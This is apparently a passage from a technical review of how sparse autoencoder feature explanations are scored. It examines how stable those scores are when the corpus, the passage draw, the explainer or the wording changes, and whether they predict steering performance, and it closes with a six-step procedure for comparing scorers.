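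*Top-k overlap* measures how similar the lists of the k highest-scoring features from two runs are. The overlap, J, is the IoU of the two lists. Two random lists from N features would have an overlap of about k / (2N − k), and the *lift* over chance is J divided by this value. With 250 features and lists of ten, random lists share 0.4 features on average. Lists that share one feature have a lift of 2.6, and identical lists have a lift of 49.

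### What changes when the pipeline changes

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures to test whether explanation scores are stable enough to compare SAEs across papers. It studies one layer each from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Its main SAEs are BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token separately.

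They scored features with simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity (the average precision from section 6), aiming for about 250 features per experiment. Gemini Flash was always the judge. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

- *Corpus.* They took the passages from the Pile (the general text collection used to train the SAEs), from C4 (web text), from Wikipedia or from computer code.
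- *Draw.* They made five random selections of ten passages for each feature, from a pool of its 100 strongest.
- *Explainer.* They had either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini write the explanation.
- *Wording.* They scored the original explanation and three paraphrases with the same meaning.

A fifth experiment kept all this fixed and compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard SAEs. The next table gives the ICC for each of the first four changes, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

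| Change | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation makes little difference except in fuzzing. Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the paraphrases, which could inflate these figures, but paraphrases by GPT-4o mini gave similar results for simulation and detection on Pythia (0.80 and 0.87). A new corpus or a new sample, however, changes the ranking of the features almost completely.

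A feature may behave differently in code and in an encyclopedia, so a low value across corpora is not necessarily a fault, as van der Ben and colleagues point out. A low value across draws can't be explained this way. On Pythia, the top-ten lists from two draws had on average fewer than one feature in common when features were scored by simulation, detection or purity, and slightly more than two when they were scored by fuzzing. For detection, the lists before and after rewording had about nine features in common.

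Similar explanations can get different scores. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

Van der Ben and colleagues then estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores.

| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE type |
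|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Pythia, detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Pythia, purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Apertus, simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Apertus, detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
| Apertus, purity | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

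In every row, the largest of the four pipeline choices alone accounts for more variation than the type of SAE. Some percentages in the paper's main text differ from these (59% for draws in the first row, for example), but the conclusion is the same. Each row adds up to about 100% without a share for differences between features, so the percentages are shares of the variation from these five sources, not of the total variation in scores.

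### How much of this would carry over to other pipelines

The three SAEs for the same layer may have scored alike because they are similar, in which case a good score should not separate them. The features under study can still matter, since changing from SAE latents to neurons in section 5 lowered the median fuzzing score by 0.14, far more than the gaps between SAEs here. The study supports only the narrower warning that differences between similar SAEs are small enough for the pipeline's effects to obscure them. Chanin's audit is consistent with this, as most benchmark metrics in it barely separated similar SAEs.

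Even in these data, the effect of SAE type is not always negligible. On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.700 on detection and the Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.619. Based on the published standard deviations, the effect size is about 0.7. Van der Ben and colleagues describe all the differences between SAE types on Apertus as small, but their own convention would call this one medium to large.

Across draws, the change they recommend testing first, fuzzing had the highest ICC of the four scores on both models. Detection, which they call the most stable score overall, is clearly better when the explainer or the wording changes. Their verdict that fuzzing is unreliable under every change is therefore also too simple.

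Fuzzing probably had little chance to do well because its averages were between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5, which left hardly any signal to repeat. Its median in the study by Paulo and colleagues was 0.76. The test by van der Ben and colleagues seems to put the wrong marks inside firing passages, which is the harder version that EleutherAI's judge failed in section 5.

The features' scores also differed little from each other. Each detection test had at most ten firing and ten non-firing passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05 or more. Across draws, the standard deviation between features was only about 0.05. If most features are within one answer of each other, their order will change from draw to draw even with a fairly consistent judge, and the ICC will be low, as in the worked example above. Many features had fewer test cases because the corpus had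 only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. Of the 258 Pythia features that fired somewhere in the Pile sample, only 143 had ten firing passages.

A larger test would probably give more stable scores. If two scores have independent errors, their expected correlation is at most the square root of the product of their ICCs. For detection and fuzzing on Pythia, with draws as the source of error, that limit is √(0.18 × 0.35), or 0.25. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 with 200 test passages per feature. Their two scores shared the same explanations, so the errors weren't independent, but the gap between 0.25 and 0.73 is large enough to suggest that their scores were more repeatable.

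Van der Ben and colleagues say that average scores look stable and hide the instability of single features. This is true for detection and fuzzing, but average simulation and purity scores were themselves unstable. Across the five draws on Pythia, average detection stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, while average simulation ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 and average purity from 0.30 to 0.62.

Independent draws should not vary this much, because with more than 200 features, random variation in the average simulation score should be about 0.02. The two models' scores also moved together, with simulation highest in the third draw and lowest in the fifth for both. Something common to all features must have changed between draws, but the paper gives no explanation. A random seed that affected how the software built every test could be the cause, and Chen found similar seed problems in other scoring software.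 The published simulation prompt also differs from the paper's description, asking for one number per passage instead of a prediction for every token.

These shifts also lower the ICC for draws, because the version that van der Ben and colleagues used counts a shift in all features as variation within each one. I made a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, and removing the shifts would raise the Pythia values for simulation and purity from about zero to about 0.12. That is still poor, and the shifts don't affect top-k overlap. The finding that the lists barely repeat therefore holds for this pipeline, but the share of variation due to draws may be overstated.

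Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers repeat an evaluation several times before interpreting it, and treat an ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 as a warning. The lift threshold is very lenient. With 250 features, two lists of ten pass if they share a single feature. Their reporting checklist covers the corpus, the selection of passages, the number of draws, the explainer and a measure of stability. They kept the judge fixed, but the checklist should include it too, because a smaller judge lowered fuzzing scores by 0.06 in section 5.

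### Do higher explanation scores go with better steering?

A score can be repeatable and still fail to predict how useful an SAE is for a researcher's purpose. One common use is *steering*, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with better explanation scores also steer better, using the 90 SAEs mentioned in section 5, which covered three language models, five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity.

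The explanation score came from SAEBench's test and the steering score from AxBench. In AxBench, a judge gives the output three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so its maximum is 2. The steering test covered 100 latents per SAE and used ten instructions, five to choose the steering strength and five to measure the result.

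*Kendall's τ* between the two rankings was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores order the same way, minus the share they order differently. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better explanation score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The relationship varied with sparsity. τ was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and −0.22 among those with about 520. There were only 15 SAEs at each level, however, and the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives an interval of −0.59 to 0.16 for the second value. Noise in either score also lowers τ. Chanin found that two single runs of SAEBench's explanation test must differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable, and the steering test is small, with only five instructions per latent.

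Many latents hardly steer, so Wang and colleagues next selected the ones with a strong effect on the output. They amplified one latent at a time and favoured those that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, in either direction. Average steering scores rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Wang and colleagues tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably exaggerates the gain. Even the improved scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2.

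After this selection, τ was −0.07, with an interval of −0.20 to 0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer best. In the 2025 version, this τ compares the explanation score with each SAE's *percentage gain* from selection, not with its final steering score. An SAE that steers badly at first can double its score more easily than one that starts well. SAEs with better explanation scores tended to start higher, so τ could be near zero for the gain and still be positive for the final score. The conference version describes this comparison as using the steering score after selection and still reports a τ of about zero, which would support the conclusion better.

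The explanations in this study describe what makes a latent fire. Paulo and colleagues had already found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores (section 5). Explanation scores are therefore a poor way to choose latents for steering. Directly measuring the latents' effect on the output worked much better.

### A procedure for comparing scores

1. *Use the same features, passages and judge.* To compare two scorers, run both on the same explanations. Two SAEs have no features in common, so use the same corpus and the same selection rules for both, and report how many latents fired too rarely to score.
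2. *Adjust each score for chance.* Calculate the baseline from the actual test set, using the best rule that ignores the explanation. Also report the base rate and the source of the negatives, since the adjustment doesn't correct for either.
3. *Repeat the draws.* Each repetition needs new passages for the explainer and new test passages. To compare single features, average their scores over several draws. If one draw has an ICC of R, the average of m draws has an ICC of mR / (1 + (m − 1)R). Reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws for detection on Pythia and six for fuzzing. If the average over all features changes a lot between draws, look for a fault in the software before going on.
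4. *Compare paired differences, with an interval.* For two explanations of each feature, subtract the scores feature by feature. For two SAEs, subtract their averages draw by draw. Suppose the differences in five draws are 0.03, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.00. Their average is 0.02, with a 95% interval from just above 0.00 to 0.04, so the first SAE is probably better on this test, but perhaps by very little. A claim about a type of SAE also requires several training runs of each type.
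5. *Report rank agreement.* Give the rank correlation between the two scorers over all features, and the overlap of their top lists as a number of shared features. Compare these with the agreement between two draws of the same scorer. If fuzzing agrees with detection as well as it agrees with itself, the remaining disagreement may be only noise.
6. *Read the cases where the scorers disagree most.* A high fuzzing score with a low detection score often means that the explanation names the right tokens and leaves out their context, as with the latent for "is" in section 5. A high detection score with a low simulation score suggests that it describes the right passages but not the tokens that matter in them. If the scores differ and the explanation looks right on both counts, check the test passages and the judge's answers.
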